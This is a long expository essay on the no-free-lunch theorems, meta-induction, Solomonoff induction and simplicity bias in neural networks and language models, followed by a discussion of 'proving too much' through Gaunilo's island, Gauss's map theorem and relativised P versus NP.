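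Even where the account works, the user still has to justify her model. She may have arrived at it through an earlier inference, but that inference has its own assumptions, and if we trace these back we soon reach some that didn't come from machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that we then face Hume's original problem, which the theorems haven't made any deeper.

### Whether past success can justify a bias

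The most natural defence of a model is that similar models have worked before. The commuter, for example, may know the complete behaviour of twenty other bus routes, all of which ran late exactly when it rained. She might reasonably expect the same of the twenty-first.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies here too, in a result they call meta-no-free-lunch. Each route has one of 1,024 possible lists of outcomes. If the lists are numbered from 1 to 1,024, predicting the next route's list is an ordinary learning problem, with the route as the input and the list's number as the output. Suppose there are thirty routes and she has tried twenty. The other ten can have 1,024^10 combinations of lists, and each list occurs for the twenty-first route in exactly 1,024^9 of them. If all combinations count equally, then even after twenty routes have obeyed the rain rule, the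 list that obeys it is no likelier than any other for the twenty-first.

Suppose there are N problems, each with n inputs and k possible outputs, and someone has solved m of them completely. The remaining problems then have k^((N−m)n) possible combinations of target functions. Each possible target function for the next problem appears in k^((N−m−1)n) of those combinations.

Wolpert makes the same point with two professors, Smith and Jones, who compete at designing search algorithms. Smith has won most of the contests. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will suddenly start winning. The two observers do equally well on average over all possible universes, even if Jones has only ever submitted random search.

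Evolution doesn't supply the first useful bias if it starts from an even mixture of all possible functions. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born to compute some function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures that return that number survive. Suppose that the population starts as an even mixture and the first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 6,859 is still alive, and if the fourth day brings a new number, only one in nineteen of these survives, which is no better than chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed the first three tests, but it hasn't made the others any better at the fourth.

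A small initial bias changes this. If one in a thousand of the original creatures returned every number unchanged, such creatures would make up about 87 percent of the survivors after three days, and about 88 percent of all survivors would pass the fourth test. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started with such a bias, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

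*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the argument to the choice of terms used to describe a problem. If an analyst looks for a procedure to check whether the description is adequate, choosing that procedure raises the same question.

The counts in these examples are open to the objection about the coin, since giving equal weight to every combination of bus routes means assuming that we can learn nothing about one route from another. But Ebtekar and colleagues also conclude, without relying on the weights, that past success can't be the *root* justification of a bias, because a learner needs some bias before it can learn anything from past success. A person who always expects reversals could defend that habit the same way, by arguing that it will succeed next time because it has failed every time so far. Past success is still a good reason for anyone who grants that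 bus routes in one town tend to be alike, and on the local view, they can grant that without further proof.

### Following whichever methods have done best

Schurz believes that one can escape Hume's circle through *meta-induction*, which means tracking how well other methods predict and basing one's own predictions on theirs accordingly. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg describes this as a refinement of an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, supported by results from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning.

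The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far. Wolpert thinks this version seldom goes far wrong, but Schurz points out that it isn't always optimal. Suppose a diner has two friends, one who predicts a tasty bowl every morning and one who never does. He copies the friend who has been right more often, or the optimist when they are tied. If the bowls alternate between bad and tasty, starting with a bad one, he is wrong every morning, although each friend is right half the time.

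He can protect himself by averaging his friends' predictions. Each morning he announces their weighted average as the probability that the bowl will be tasty, and whenever a friend is wrong, he multiplies that friend's weight by a fixed factor below 1. On the record N T N T …, the two weights stay close together, so he announces a probability near 1/2 and does about as well as either friend.

His *regret* is the difference between his total error and that of the friend who turns out to have done best. With K friends, n mornings and a suitable factor, his regret is at most

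√( n ln K / 2 ).

For ten friends and a thousand mornings, this is about 34 errors, or 3.4 percentage points a morning. Over 100,000 mornings, it falls to about 0.34 points a morning. The bound holds for every possible sequence of bowls, including one designed by an enemy. Like the guarantee for cross-validation, it only limits error relative to a list, so a diner with ten foolish friends will still do badly. But it doesn't require independent examples or an unchanging source.

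Schurz then argues that we can show mathematically, without circularity, that it is reasonable to follow the methods with the best records. In our world, those have been methods based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. He concludes that we are justified in using them now, and would have reason to stop if they began to fail.

This seems to clash with the theorem that all learners do equally well on average. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, aims to resolve the conflict. An example with a hundred breakfasts shows how both results can be true. Over all 2^100 possible records, the optimist and the diner who averages his two friends' predictions each make 50 errors on average. If every bowl is bad, the optimist makes 100 errors and the diner fewer than 6. On records where the optimist does better, his lead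 is at most 6 errors. The diner's occasional large gains balance the optimist's small but more frequent ones, so the averages are equal.

Wolpert accepts the guarantee and calls it a free lunch of a special kind. The theorems compare methods by their separate averages, whereas a regret bound compares two methods on the same sequence. He denies that this solves Hume's problem, because under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory one should choose by expected error, and comparisons on the same sequence give no reason to prefer either method. He also doubts that the guarantee is much use to scientists, who consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every observation.

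Schurz answers that, for endless sequences, the uniform distribution gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction beats some other method in the long run. There are uncountably many such worlds, and they are the only ones in which any intelligent method of prediction can succeed, so he thinks it is a mistake to rule them out in advance. He makes a more modest case for short runs, where meta-induction incurs a small regret but does well when the world is regular and avoids very large losses when it isn't.

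Part of this disagreement is about what to do without a distribution over problems. Wolpert recommends minimising expected error, which requires such a distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think there may not be one. Someone who agrees with them can't calculate an expected error, so a bound that holds for every sequence is more attractive.

Wolpert also objects that, for any method of this kind, there are distributions under which the method fails and its exact opposite succeeds. Schurz grants this, but replies that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If she adds the opposite method to her list, her success will approach that method's success wherever it is best. But with the longer list she is using a new method, whose own opposite isn't on the list. Putnam's learners had the same problem, since each improved learner still failed on some sequence.

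The guarantee covers a fixed list of prediction methods, but people keep inventing new ones. Sterkenburg therefore contends that Schurz's argument needs a notion of optimality that allows for a growing list. Ebtekar and colleagues take up Schurz's idea that only accessible methods matter. Nobody should mind doing worse than a program that already contains next year's sports results, because nobody could have written that program this year.

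## How much one learner can do in a world with regularities

The diner who averaged his friends' predictions could add many more friends to his list without raising the bound on his regret by much. A learner can prepare for many kinds of regularity in the same way, and coin tosses show how little it can lose by doing so.

### The price of breadth on a hundred coin tosses

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads before each toss. Her *logarithmic loss* on a toss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to the side that came up. She loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and two bits if it was 1/4. Her total loss is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the whole record, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Someone who always says 50-50 gives every record of 100 tosses the probability 1/2^100, so she loses exactly 100 bits.

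After h heads and t tails, *Laplace's rule of succession* gives heads the probability

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

A learner can forecast each toss of a coin by averaging evenly over coins of every possible bias. On a record of 100 heads, the successive probabilities it gives to heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 100/101. Each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator, so the product is 1/101 and the total loss is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

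Now take a record with 50 heads and 50 tails. Whatever their order, the denominators run from 2 to 101, and the numerators run from 1 to 50 twice, once for the heads and once for the tails. The record therefore has the probability

(50! × 50!) / 101! = 1 / (101 × C(100, 50)),

where C(100, 50), about 10^29, is the number of ways to arrange 50 heads among 100 tosses. The loss is log₂ 101 + log₂ C(100, 50) = 6.7 + 96.3, or about 103 bits.

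In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, compares Laplace's rule with a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. The same formulas give each forecaster's loss in bits.

| Record of 100 tosses | Always 50-50 | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 100 | 45.4 | 6.7 |
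| 73 heads | 100 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| 50 heads | 100 | 117.2 | 103.0 |
| 7 heads | 100 | 178.9 | 40.6 |

Someone who correctly assumes from the start that the coin's bias is 73 percent does only about 3 bits better than Laplace's rule, and does far worse than the rule if the bias is different.

Laplace's rule does worse than always predicting 50-50 on about 96 percent of all possible records, but never by more than about 3 bits, and on other records it does better by up to 93 bits. Averaged over every record, its loss is 2.3 bits higher. The averages differ because logarithmic loss is one of the scores for which the averaged theorem fails. Under a uniform distribution, always predicting 50-50 is the best policy.

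The probabilities of all records must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Laplace's rule makes 100 heads in a row more than 10^28 times as probable as 50-50 does, yet it lowers the probability of any other record of 100 tosses by at most a factor of about 8. This is possible because the reductions are spread over an enormous number of records. The disadvantage also grows slowly with the number of tosses. On a million tosses that split evenly, the total log loss of Laplace's rule is less than 10 bits higher than that of 50-50.

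### Adding more patterns

Laplace's rule looks only at how many heads there have been. If heads and tails alternate, it still loses 103 bits on 100 tosses. A forecaster can cover this case by adding a second method and taking a weighted average of the two, much as the diner did with his friends. If method i has starting weight w, the mixture gives every record at least w times the probability that method i gives it. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of method i by at most

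log₂ (1/w)

bits, however long the record is.

Suppose a learner puts half the weight on 50-50 and divides the rest equally among a million definite patterns. On any record of tosses, she loses at most one bit more than someone who always says 50-50. If one of her million patterns is the true one, she loses at most 21 bits in total, even over a billion tosses.

In his reply to Chollet's argument against general intelligence, Yudkowsky uses this idea to order predictors from less to more general. Always guessing a 73 percent chance of heads is best for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person can also spot the pattern in H T T H T T H T T, where Laplace's rule only approaches a 1/3 probability of heads. Solomonoff induction,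 an ideal method that nobody can run, would be more general still.

Yudkowsky argues that the later predictors in this ordering do well in a wider range of the environments that our world tends to produce, and need not do much worse in a world without patterns. They do not always beat the earlier ones. With 73 heads, for example, the fixed guess is slightly ahead of Laplace's rule.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

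A forecaster who wants to include every pattern needs a way to list them all and divide the weights among them, and computer programs provide both.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. Lattimore and Hutter contrast a string of a million 1s, which a very short program can print, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a program about a million bits long.

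Nearly all strings, like the coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, so at most a share 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings can be shortened by k bits or more. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. A problem drawn uniformly at random therefore almost never has a pattern that a short program could express.

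Ray Solomonoff proposed his method of prediction in 1964. In the form that *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out, a string x has the probability

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The language must be one in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. The probability that the next symbol is a is then P(xa) / P(x).

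Suppose that only two programs fit the tosses so far. One is 20 bits long and predicts heads, and the other is 30 bits long and predicts tails. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), so heads is 1,024 times as probable as tails. In a real case, infinitely many programs fit, and the prediction includes the weights of all of them.

Predicting by this rule is called *Solomonoff induction*. If some program of 500 bits generates the whole sequence, then P(x) is always at least 2^(−500), so the total loss never exceeds 500 bits. Someone who always predicts 50-50 loses one bit per toss, so their loss reaches 500 bits after 500 tosses and keeps growing.

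### Learning when simple problems are more likely

The guarantee limits the total loss, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that it doesn't show when the errors will come. This matters for the diner in the earlier examples, who studies a batch of bowls and then gets no further feedback. Lattimore and Hutter therefore asked what happens to the averaged theorem in her situation if simple target functions are more probable than complex ones. They took the probabilities from a version of Solomonoff's formula that they rescaled to make the probabilities add up to 1.

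They proved that, for two possible outputs and any fixed number of unseen inputs, some learner has an average error below 1/2 once the total number of inputs is large enough. Learners therefore no longer all have the same average error.

1. The function that always outputs 1 is so simple that its probability stays above some fixed value, however many inputs there are.
2. If all the training outputs are 1, the learner predicts 1 everywhere else. Only a fixed number of other functions fit these data, and their combined probability shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.
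3. If the training data contain any 0, the learner ignores them and gives one constant answer. "Always 0" and "always 1" have errors that add up to 1 on every function, so at least one of the two constants has an average error of 1/2 or less over these cases.
4. The gain from the first case therefore brings the overall average below 1/2.

A learner that always predicts the opposite has an average error above 1/2, so learners no longer all have the same average error. Lattimore and Hutter still call the result "extremely weak", since the gain could be tiny.

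They also proved a stronger result about a learner that picks the simplest function that fits its training data. If the training inputs are well spread, they make up a small share of a large and easily described set, and the target has complexity K, the error on unseen inputs is at most roughly

2K / (number of training examples),

plus some constants. With K = 500 bits and 50,000 examples, this comes to about 2 percent, and the constants could double it. The result assumes no distribution over targets. It applies to each target separately, and promises little for complex ones.

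The condition about spread is necessary. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and the output is the first digit. If a learner is trained on only the first eight inputs, every training output is 0, so it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and be wrong each time. Choosing the training inputs by tossing a coin makes such a lopsided sample unlikely.

### Simplicity in data and in networks

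Whether any of this helps depends on how simple real problems are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by compressing data. An ordinary compression program reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the data were shuffled, so much of the saving came from order in the text. Such a data set, if drawn uniformly at random, would have less than a 1 in 10^1,000,000,000 chance of compressing as well as the unshuffled reviews did.

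This rules out a uniform distribution but, as Wolpert stressed, a non-uniform world does not favour any particular learner. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also looked at whether the learners people use suit the regularities in the data.

One experiment applied a small convolutional network, a design for images built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, to tables of data on matters such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column of a table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the network still predicted well on new cases.

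To explain this, they used a relative of the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. If a classifier has a description of K bits, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most

√( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of examples. This bound needs no short list of candidates, because complexity takes the place of the list's length. A classifier with a description of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples has, with 99 percent probability, a gap of at most about 6 percentage points. For the networks trained on tables, the bound came close to the actual error, so the simplicity of the solutions was enough to account for most of their success. The experiment covered tables that people had thought worth predicting, and it does not show that an image network is the best choice for them.

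Another experiment combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a much larger one, ViT. Each does well on different amounts of data. The combined model averages their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The table shows accuracy on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on the much larger ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
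| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and scored 3 points below it on the third. As with the coin forecasters, covering both cases reduced performance only slightly.

### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models, which assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. They generated number sequences from small formulas built with addition, multiplication and integer division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probabilities as their complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's formula. Larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities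 than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text and may have learned this preference from it. To test whether training was the source, Goldblum and colleagues also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from versions of the older model GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. For these sequences, they measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence by repetition.

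| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 98.4 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 98.0 |
| GPT-2, trained (smallest to largest) | 60.8, 48.4, 46.3 |

The difference for untrained networks is statistically beyond doubt but less than half a percent, so training accounts for nearly all of the preference for simple sequences in this test. However, the average would drop by this much if about one untrained network in 270 repeated a single symbol a hundred times and the rest behaved like coin tosses. Coin tosses would produce such a repetition about once in 2^99 sequences. Untrained networks can therefore give simple sequences vastly more probability than a uniform distribution does, even though most of their output looks random.

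Researchers had already found that such a preference depends on how the network is built. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) noted that these networks are unlikely to produce some simple functions. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) repeated an experiment that had found a simplicity bias and showed that the bias could almost vanish with other settings.

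Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, confirmed that an untrained GPT-2 produces fairly compressible sequences. They traced this to particular components, including the activation function, which transforms a unit's input into its output. Networks that use the common function ReLU tend to produce simple outputs, while those that use a sine function tend to produce complex ones. They built a network with no bias toward low or high frequencies and found it practically useless.

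A preference for simplicity can also hurt a learner. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by whether the sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. With M = 10, a ReLU network learned the rule. With M = 7 or 4, where the answer changes more often as the sum grows, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned them. Teney and colleagues conclude that networks work well because people have settled on components that match the data they care about. This supports both the claim that one kind of learner can be useful in many areas and Wolpert's view that its success depends on a fit with the world.

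Wan and Mei make the stronger claim, in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), that language models approximate Solomonoff induction itself. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim tested this claim with the mixture bound in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). If a mixture gives a weight of one tenth to a simple frequency-counting rule closely related to Laplace's, it can never do worse than that rule by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They had 26 models of up to 35 billion parameters predict streams of digits. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits worse than the counting rule, the median was 36.5 bits worse and the worst was 128 bits worse.

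The choice of one tenth matters because a mixture may give the counting rule less weight. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a smaller weight, but others kept falling further behind. Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to purely statistical language models and consider the newest systems, which combine such models with explicit programs, better candidates.

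### Simple in which language?

Complexity depends on the programming language. The rival function f₂ from the example with the numbers 0 to 18 would be simpler than f₁(x) = x in a language with f₂ as a built-in command, even though it looks contrived. Any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, since a language can always give the most probable outcomes the shortest names.

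People also disagree about which measure of simplicity matters. *The Density of Thought* (2026) measured a sentence's complexity by the depth of its grammatical structure. Across ten language models from 2019 to 2023, complex sentences were 1.4 to 1.5 times as probable as simple ones. A model can therefore favour simple number sequences while also favouring complex sentences.

The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. Anyone can write an interpreter for one language in another, so the complexity of a string in the two languages differs by at most the length of the interpreter. This length is the same for all strings, so it matters less as they get longer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, answers that this works only if we choose the two languages before the string, because for any given string we can find two languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

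Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute notion of simplicity exists, and propose *accessibility* in its place. A piece of information is accessible to someone if a short instruction can obtain it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. They therefore give Solomonoff induction access to a store q of all the information available to the observer, including every programming language she has, so nobody has to decide on the one true language. By this standard, f₁ is also more accessible than f₂. A short program can settle on f₁ after learning only that the output for 4 is 4, while nobody could single out f₂ before seeing all three observations.

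This reply makes the choice of language much less important. An interpreter may be very long, but a program now needs only the interpreter's address in the store. The choice still matters somewhat because some languages will have shorter addresses than others.

### What a better predictor must already contain

With the store in place, Ebtekar and colleagues prove a theorem about any rival predictor. Let x be the data and p the rival's code. Then

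(loss of Solomonoff induction with q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ I(p : x) + c.

Here I(p : x) is the information that the rival's code p contains about the data x beyond what is in q. It is the number of bits by which Solomonoff induction's loss on x would fall if it had p as well as q. The constant c depends only on the reference computer.

The proof has three steps.

1. If Solomonoff induction had access to the rival's code, one of the programs in its mixture would simply run that code. By the mixture bound, its loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant.
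2. Adding the store q raises the loss by at most another constant, because some program in the mixture ignores q.
3. By definition, taking p away again raises the loss by I(p : x).

Suppose x is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Solomonoff induction will lose about 1,000 bits on it. A rival whose code contains the record loses nothing, and its lead is no larger than the information it had in advance. If the rival's code instead contains 1,000 other random digits, the code is just as long, but those digits are unrelated to x, so the theorem allows the rival almost no lead. An older bound based on the length of the rival's code would have allowed a lead of about 1,000 bits in both cases.

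A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a program of r bits generates predictors, with or without random numbers, those predictors contain on average at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. A short program therefore needs luck to produce a rival that contains much information about the data.

The theorem holds for every possible x and assumes no distribution over problems. It guarantees only that nobody can expect to use the information available to build a much better predictor than Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction will still predict badly on patternless data, as the no-free-lunch theorems require, and a predictor that already contains the answers will beat it.

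Ebtekar and colleagues think this improves on the argument of Goldblum and colleagues, who appeal to the low complexity of real data. Anyone who makes this appeal has to specify the language in which complexity is measured, and if the appeal relies on past success, the meta-no-free-lunch result applies to it.

### An ideal that nobody can compute

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, since no program can decide in general whether another program will ever produce more output. One can compute a series of estimates that approach the right prediction, but cannot know how close the latest estimate is. A real forecaster has to stop at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if she stops by a computable rule, her method is an ordinary program, and Putnam's argument shows that it fails on some computable sequence.

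Solomonoff suggested that his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance, because for any practical method, one can choose a language and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation of the ideal. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. To the objection that the ideal method cannot be computed, defenders reply that it has computable approximations. To the objection that it depends on the choice of language, they reply that different versions of the ideal come to agree in the long run. But two approximations need not come to agree, so defenders cannot use both replies at once.

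Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff induction succeeds because it favors simplicity. It succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable pattern, and a mixture that weighted those patterns quite differently would also succeed. He seems right about the long run. Over a short record the weights matter a great deal, as the bound log₂ (1/w) shows, but that is also when the choice of language matters most.

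Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people can still learn from such an ideal. They use Solomonoff induction to describe the best possible use of data with unlimited computing time, and leave the trade-off between data and time to others. Their theorem suggests the practical aim of doing almost as well as any predictor that needs far less computing power than one's own system. Lattimore and Hutter add that ordinary compression programs can approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and that such approximations have had some success in grouping data and in learning from rewards.

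### How large the constants are

Lattimore and Hutter estimate the constants in their error bound at around 100 to 500 bits each, which is tolerable with 50,000 examples. But the commuter's bus problem has only ten inputs with two possible outputs each, so its whole solution fits in 10 bits. A guarantee that allows 100 bits of extra loss is useless to her, while Laplace's rule added only 3 bits of loss on 100 tosses.

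A specialised rival can also have a far larger lead if it uses background knowledge that the universal learner lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues think this is the main reason earlier guarantees were weak in practice, so they put the background knowledge into the store. They add that choosing a suitable reference computer can keep the remaining constants in their theorems small. Even so, a universal learner could match the commuter's forecasts in her first week only if its store already included something about rain and traffic.

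## What it means for an argument to prove too much

Critics of the three-line argument against general machine intelligence object that its steps would also rule out human intelligence. Objections of this kind are much older than computers, and the best-known one concerns an island.

### Gaunilo's island

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk, believed he could prove God's existence from a definition. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks, 2005) sets out the proof line by line, roughly as follows.

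1. God is, by definition, the being than which nobody can conceive a greater.
2. Anyone who understands this definition has God in mind, even someone who denies that God exists.
3. Suppose that God exists in the mind only, and not in reality.
4. Existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone, and people can conceive of God as existing in reality.
5. They can therefore conceive of something greater than God, which contradicts the definition. So God exists in reality.

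Gaunilo, a monk, replied to Anselm around 1079 with *In Behalf of the Fool*. He imagines a lost island more excellent than every other land. Anyone who hears of it understands the description, so the island exists in his mind. If it existed only there, any real country would be more excellent, contradicting the description. So by the same reasoning, the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that it would be foolish to offer this proof or to accept it.

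This is an instance of the *proves-too-much test*, which checks whether an argument, applied unchanged to another case, yields a conclusion known to be false. The test runs as follows, with C for the original conclusion and C* for the new one.

1. The argument leads to C in one case.
2. The same steps lead to C* in another case.
3. C* is false.
4. So at least one of the argument's premises or steps is wrong.

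Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, observes that critics may mean different things by this charge. If the argument's form is valid, the charge shows that a premise is false. If the premises are true, it shows that the form is invalid. If the arguer only wanted to lend the conclusion some support, it shows that the support is inconclusive. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog essay *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) gives an example. A father tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal, and she answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her answer refutes the father's argument if he meant that all criminals are bad influences. If he meant only that criminals are bad influences more often than other people, his argument still lends his conclusion some support.

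The test resembles proof by contradiction, in which one assumes a statement is true, derives a contradiction and concludes that the statement is false. Anselm's argument has this form, since its third line is an assumption he wants to refute. Gaunilo assumed instead that Anselm's *argument* was sound, and concluded that it wasn't. He did not conclude that God doesn't exist, and he praised the rest of Anselm's book.

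The test requires C* to be false, not merely disliked, so it differs from an appeal to unwelcome consequences, though the two are easy to confuse. If a diner refuses to believe that her oats have gone off because she would then have no breakfast, her reason is not evidence about the oats. C* also doesn't have to be a consequence of C. The island's existence doesn't follow from God's existence, but the same reasoning appears to establish both.

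### How an arguer can reply

The test works only if the same steps apply to the second case and C* is false. An arguer can therefore accept C* or show that the two cases differ in a way that matters to the argument. If he can do neither, he has to give up a premise.

Sutton (2015), in *Biting Gaunilo's Bullet*, recommends accepting that Gaunilo's perfect island exists, since Gaunilo gave no argument against its existence. Plato held that every kind of thing has a perfect original, Anselm was a Platonist, and many believers expect heaven to be a perfect world, which may well have islands. Sutton suggests that an excellent island, judged as an island, should lie in deep, permanent water, far from other land, and be neither a continent nor a sandbar, and he nominates Réunion, in the Indian Ocean.

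This is consistent, but it gets harder to accept with every new case. Sutton is willing to say the same of any kind of thing with an objective standard of greatness, perhaps including toads. A doubter who began by wondering about God would then also have to believe in a perfect toad. *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses a saying philosophers have for such standoffs, "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". One person trusts the premises and accepts the odd conclusion, while another is so sure the conclusion is false that he rejects a premise. Logic alone doesn't determine which of them is right, so the test is only as strong as the evidence against C*.

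Anselm argued that God and the island differ. He answered that his reasoning fits only the being than which no greater can be conceived, and promised that if anyone could fit it to something else, he would "give him his lost island, not to be lost again". He held that anything that doesn't exist can be conceived as having a beginning, whereas the greatest conceivable being could have none. This does separate God from islands, but it adds a premise to the original proof, whose steps are the same for both.

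Speaks points out that the two arguments have the same form, so a defender has to find a premise that is true of God and false of the island. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that an island could always have more palm trees or better coconuts, so nobody can have a greatest conceivable island in mind. Nicholas Everitt and others replied that too many coconuts would be a nuisance, so there is an ideal number. Plantinga may be wrong, but he gave the right kind of answer, because he targeted a specific premise that would fail only for the island.

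Gaunilo also suggested which premise Anselm should give up. He argued that we can picture a stranger we hear about because we know what people are like, but we know nothing like God. He therefore doubted that a person who merely understands the words has God in mind. An arguer can replace a withdrawn premise with a weaker one, but the result is a new argument, and a critic can apply the same test to it. *Was Gaunilo Right in His Criticism of Anselm?* (Woleński 2012) argues that a "contemporary Gaunilo" could repeat the objection against modern versions of the proof.

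### What a successful test leaves open

Even someone who is convinced by the island knows only that Anselm's argument goes wrong somewhere. Finding the error takes further work.

The test also does not show that C is false, which would require a separate argument against C. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex imagines someone who argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. A critic replies that marriage would then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. The critic has found a fault in the argument, but slavery is still wrong. A better argument would start from the fact that slaves could not leave.

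When one of the premises is a mathematical theorem, the test gives more information about where the error is. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved a theorem in the 1820s implying that no flat map of any part of a sphere can show all distances at the same scale. Suppose someone argues as follows.

1. No flat map of the world shows all distances at the same scale.
2. A useful map would have to show all distances at the same scale.
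3. So no flat map of the world is useful.

Gauss's theorem applies to every patch of a sphere, however small, so the same argument would prove that a street map of Paris is useless. But people use one to find their way around every day. The theorem is true, and the conclusion follows from the two lines above it, so the second line, the linking premise, must be false.

The argument against general machine intelligence has the same structure. If its steps lead to a false conclusion in another case, the no-free-lunch theorems are still true, and the error is in the premise that links them to intelligence. This holds only if the first premise states the theorems correctly and they apply to both cases. A loose paraphrase, such as the claim that all learners are equally good, has not been proved, so the error could be there instead.

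An arguer can sometimes repair the linking premise by weakening it, for example to say that a map for measuring distances needs to show them at *nearly* the same scale. A plan of Paris meets this requirement and a map of the world doesn't, so the new premise yields a sensible conclusion about world maps without ruling out street plans. But the arguer now has to say how large an error matters, and Gauss's theorem doesn't supply that number.

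### The risk of a quick refutation

Alexander likes the test because it is fast. If someone claims that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence, one can reply that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either. He also applies the test to an argument against abortion that *After Virtue* describes but does not endorse. According to the argument, a person cannot will that his mother should have aborted him, so by the Golden Rule he cannot grant other women a right to abortion. Judging this directly would require working out what it means to will something and what people owe to those who don't exist yet. Alexander instead took five seconds to think of a counterexample. If he had been conceived through rape, he could not will that a policeman had prevented it, yet policemen plainly have a right to prevent rape.

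He values speed because a bad argument can win a debate by taking longer to refute than the time allows. But an unfair use of the test can win the same way. One commenter observed that the proper answer to the charge is often a subtle distinction between the two cases, which takes time to explain and sounds like an excuse. Another pointed out that every use of the test depends on an analogy, so a critic who assumes that the cases are alike may be begging the question.

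Both complaints are fair. Speaks's method of writing the two arguments side by side helps with them, because any difference that matters must make some line true in one argument and false in the other. It also prevents a critic from attacking a careless version of the argument when a careful one is available.

### A strict version in mathematics

Computer scientists studying the classes P and NP have used a form of the test in which they can prove both that the argument's steps carry over and that the second conclusion is false. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. *NP* contains those for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right hint. For example, it is easy to check that a given round trip through a list of cities is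 shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but finding such a trip seems much harder. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are equal.

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, considered computers with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a string of symbols belongs to some set X. With an oracle for X, the two classes become P^X and NP^X. Baker and his colleagues found one oracle, A, for which the classes are equal, and another, B, for which they differ.

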